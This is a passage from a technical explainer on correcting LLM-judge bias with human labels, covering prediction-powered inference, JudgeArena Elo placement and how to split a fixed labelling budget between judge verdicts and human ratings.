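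Fiedler recommends calculating Youden's J separately for each model before sharing a correction. In biology, Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, which is clear evidence against sharing one. Sharing can still be unsafe when the J values are equal, because sensitivity and specificity each have to match. In the example with the two win rates, J is 0.4 for both models (0.7 + 0.7 − 1 and 0.8 + 0.6 − 1), yet the shared correction is off by 25 points for one of them. Fiedler's checklist for published results includes sensitivity, specificity, J, confidence intervals and a statement of whether the models share a correction.

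Splitting the answers into groups may help when the judge's error rates depend on an observable feature, though each group then needs enough human labels of its own. Lee and colleagues suggest separate rates for short and long answers, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method that lets judge accuracy vary between groups.

### Prediction-powered inference

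Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels to measure the judge's bias directly. It averages the judge's verdicts over many instructions and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labelled ones:

estimate = judge's win rate + average of (human label − judge's verdict)

This is much like the AIPW method for subsamples, with a judge's verdicts in place of predictions from older models.

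Suppose people label 100 random AlpacaEval instructions and prefer the evaluated model on 52 of them, while the judge prefers it on 58. The judge's win rate is 6 points too high on this sample. If the judge prefers the model on 60% of the other 705 instructions, subtracting those 6 points gives an estimated human win rate of 54%.

With m labelled instructions and N others, the variance is

Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / m

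The first term is small when N is large. The second depends on how often the judge and the human disagree, and it can be larger than the variance of the human labels themselves. A poor judge would then make the estimate worse. The remedy is to give the judge's part a weight λ between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the variance:

weighted estimate = λ · (estimate above) + (1 − λ) · (average human label)

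If the judge and the people agreed on 80 of the 100 labelled instructions, the best λ is 0.53 and the estimate is 53%, with a 95% interval of 45% to 61%. The human labels alone would give an interval of 42% to 62%.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that, for yes-or-no labels, no unbiased method that uses only these labels and verdicts has a lower variance. With unlimited verdicts, the weighted method multiplies the value of each human label by

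1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between human labels and the judge's verdicts. If people and judge each prefer the evaluated model half the time, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The value of 100 human labels is then as follows:

| Agreement (%) | With full weight on the judge | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 63 | 104 |
| 70 | 83 | 119 |
| 80 | 125 | 156 |
| 90 | 250 | 278 |

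AlpacaEval has only 805 instructions, which lowers the 119 to 116 and the 156 to 146.

For balanced labels, ρ also equals Cohen's kappa. The best kappa that Lushtaku and colleagues measured on Arena votes was 0.17, which would make 100 votes worth 103. By the earlier rough estimates, AlpacaEval's first GPT-4 judge would match a single crowd worker about 64% of the time, making 100 labels worth 108. Single human labels are so noisy that even a flawless judge, which would match 74% of the time, would raise that figure to only 130.

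### Tests on Arena votes

In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) applied the weighted method to 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models. They kept a small random sample of the votes, replaced the rest with GPT-4o mini's verdicts, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to both. Adding the judge's verdicts helped as much as collecting 20% to 25% more human votes, or 20% to 35% more with the other judges they tried. The 95% intervals contained the models' true strengths 95% of the time, and the rankings were closer to those from all the votes than rankings made without the judge.

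A gain of 20% to 25% corresponds to roughly 70% agreement, which is higher than expected from the kappas for the 2025 Arena votes. The models behind that gain ranged from small open ones to GPT-4 Turbo, so voters and judges probably agreed more often about which answer was better.

These guarantees require the labelled instructions to be representative. Boyeau and colleagues tested what happens when this fails by making some images in an image-recognition benchmark more likely to be labelled than others. Intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 90% of the time did so 50% of the time with 50 labels and only 16% with 500, because more labels narrowed the intervals without moving them towards the true value. Reweighting the labels restored the intended coverage, but this requires knowing how over- or underrepresented each image is. For AlpacaEval, the simplest protection is to choose the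 labelled instructions at random.

A team also can't use the human–judge difference measured on one model to correct another model's win rate. If a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, as in Lee and colleagues' simulations, its two kinds of error cancel for a model that people prefer 75% of the time, and the judge's win rate for that model is also 75%. But the judge's win rate is 60% for a model that people prefer 50% of the time. A team that labeled only the first model's outputs would see no difference to correct, and would leave the second model's win rate 10 points too high. The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects both win rates if the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

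Old labels are therefore most useful with the less precise method. AlpacaFarm's labels from 2023 could provide error rates for a new judge, but using them assumes that those rates also apply to answers from much stronger models.

### A judge no better than the evaluated model

Dorner and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference can at most halve the number of human labels needed when the judge's rate of agreement with those labels is no higher than the evaluated model's success rate. The theorem also assumes yes-or-no scores, randomly chosen labels, an unbiased estimate and a judge that agrees with the human labels at least half the time.

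An example with right and wrong answers shows where the limit comes from. A model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge marks 10 of the 100 answers wrongly. At best, the judge catches all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 right ones. Only half of its 20 rejections are then justified, so ρ² is 0.44 and 100 human labels are worth 180. As the model and the judge both approach perfection, this figure approaches 200 but never exceeds it. If the judge instead accepts all 100 answers, its verdicts contain no useful information, although they still agree with the labels 90% of the time.

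The condition fits exams better than win rates. An exam score and a judge's accuracy both measure ability, but a win rate also depends on the reference model. If a model wins half of its comparisons and the judge agrees with people 80% of the time, the theorem doesn't apply. The general limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) still applies, and with balanced labels it exceeds two once agreement passes about 85%. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone only above that same threshold.

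Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible gain on real data. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, the gain came close to two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the gain increased for every model tested and slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B. This result gives some support to AlpacaEval 2.0's use of probabilities.

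The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many errors as the evaluated model could reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of four. Today's strongest models could plausibly be that accurate when judging small models on questions with known answers. Preferences are harder to judge because much of the disagreement between judges and people comes from inconsistency in the human labels.

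### Placing a new model among existing votes

JudgeArena, the software from Lushtaku and colleagues, starts with battles that Arena users have already judged. It has a new model answer some of the same instructions, and a judge compares those answers with the ones from models already on the site. The judge's verdicts place the new model on an Elo scale alongside the old models, whose positions come from the human votes. Because the new model is compared with many others, its score depends less on any single reference model.

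To test how closely a judge can reproduce human Elo scores, the researchers replaced the human votes in 2,000 battles between 20 models with verdicts from Gemma 4 31B. The resulting scores differed from the human ones by 54 points on average. Using the judge's probabilities instead of only its choice of winner clearly reduced the error.

Lushtaku and colleagues call this a faithful approximation, but a 54-point gap means that voters prefer the higher-rated model 58% of the time, and many neighbouring models are less than 54 points apart. Some of the error may be sampling noise, since the test had only about 100 instructions per model.

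The human votes don't correct the judge's bias towards the new model, because nobody has voted on that model's answers. If the judge rates the model's style higher than people do, the full difference inflates its Elo score. A few hundred human votes on the new answers would be enough to estimate that difference and subtract it.

### Dividing a fixed budget

With enough money for either many verdicts or a few more human labels, a team has to decide how to divide it. Let T be the number of instructions the model answers and the judge scores, and m the number that people also label. The variance of the weighted estimate is

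σ² · [(1 − ρ²)/m + ρ²/T]

In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) derive the share of instructions to label. For judge scores already calibrated to match the human labels, it can be written as

m/T = √[(cost per judged instruction / cost per human label) · (1 − ρ²)/ρ²]

If this comes to 1 or more, the judge isn't worth using. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives an equivalent rule that is easy to check afterwards: the expensive labels' share of the variance should equal their share of the spending. In one of its configurations, with 1,000 prompts and 50 expensive labels, about 90% of the uncertainty came from those labels, so 50 was too few.

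*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts human evaluation at $5 per judgement, a plausible price for someone with expertise. An answer from a model that reasons at length costs about $0.05, and the judge's verdict adds almost nothing. If the judge agrees with the human labels 80% of the time, the formula for a $500 budget gives 698 judged instructions, with human labels for 93 of them (13%). Judging all 805 and labelling 91 is nearly as good. The table compares that plan with two simpler ones, for a win rate near 50%.

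| Plan | Cost | Typical error, no judge bias | Typical error, 4-point bias | Typical error, 8-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only, 805 instructions | $40 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| People only, 99 instructions | $500 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Both, 805 judged and 91 labelled | $495 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The combined plan is as accurate as using about 134 human labels alone, which would cost $675 including the answers. If the judge agreed with people only 70% of the time, the plan's typical error would be 4.9 points and the judge would add little accuracy.

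Using the judge alone is the most accurate choice if its bias is below about 4 points, and it costs a twelfth as much. But the team needs human labels to estimate that bias, and 91 labels give an estimate with a standard error of 4.7 points. That is precise enough to detect a very large bias, but not to show that the judge is nearly unbiased.

If crowd workers charge $0.30 per label, labelling all 805 instructions costs $242, plus $40 for the answers, so a team with $500 doesn't need a judge.

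A second human label on the same instruction, like a second answer from a model, usually helps less than a label on a new one, so the team should spread its labels over different instructions. It can also label more of the difficult cases. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) recommends buying more human ratings for the types of evaluation in which the judge predicts them poorly. The team then has to weight the labels to correct for the uneven sampling.

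Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this kind of targeting on Arena comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. Their method reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the usual budget, but choosing difficult cases was only slightly better than choosing at random. The expensive rater was also a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rather than a person. A small model can probably predict another model's verdicts more easily than a person's, so savings on human labels would be smaller.

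Human labels used to choose a judge also count towards the budget. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) divides its labels into three groups, for shortlisting judges, fitting the correction and choosing the final set-up. A budget of 91 labels is too small for all three, so a team would do better to choose its judge from published results. If that judge is poor, the weight λ limits its effect on the estimate. The method in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) also falls back on human data when the judge is inaccurate.

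A standard error of 4.3 points is still large. If the judge and the labellers compare two models' answers directly, the $500 plan can detect only a preference of 62–38 or stronger with 80% power. Detecting a 55–45 preference without a judge takes 784 human labels and costs about $4,000. Adding the judge's verdicts on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions reduces this only to 773 labels, because people would already be labelling nearly all of the instructions. If the judge scored about 4,000 instructions, 540 human labels would be enough, and the total cost would fall to about $2,900.
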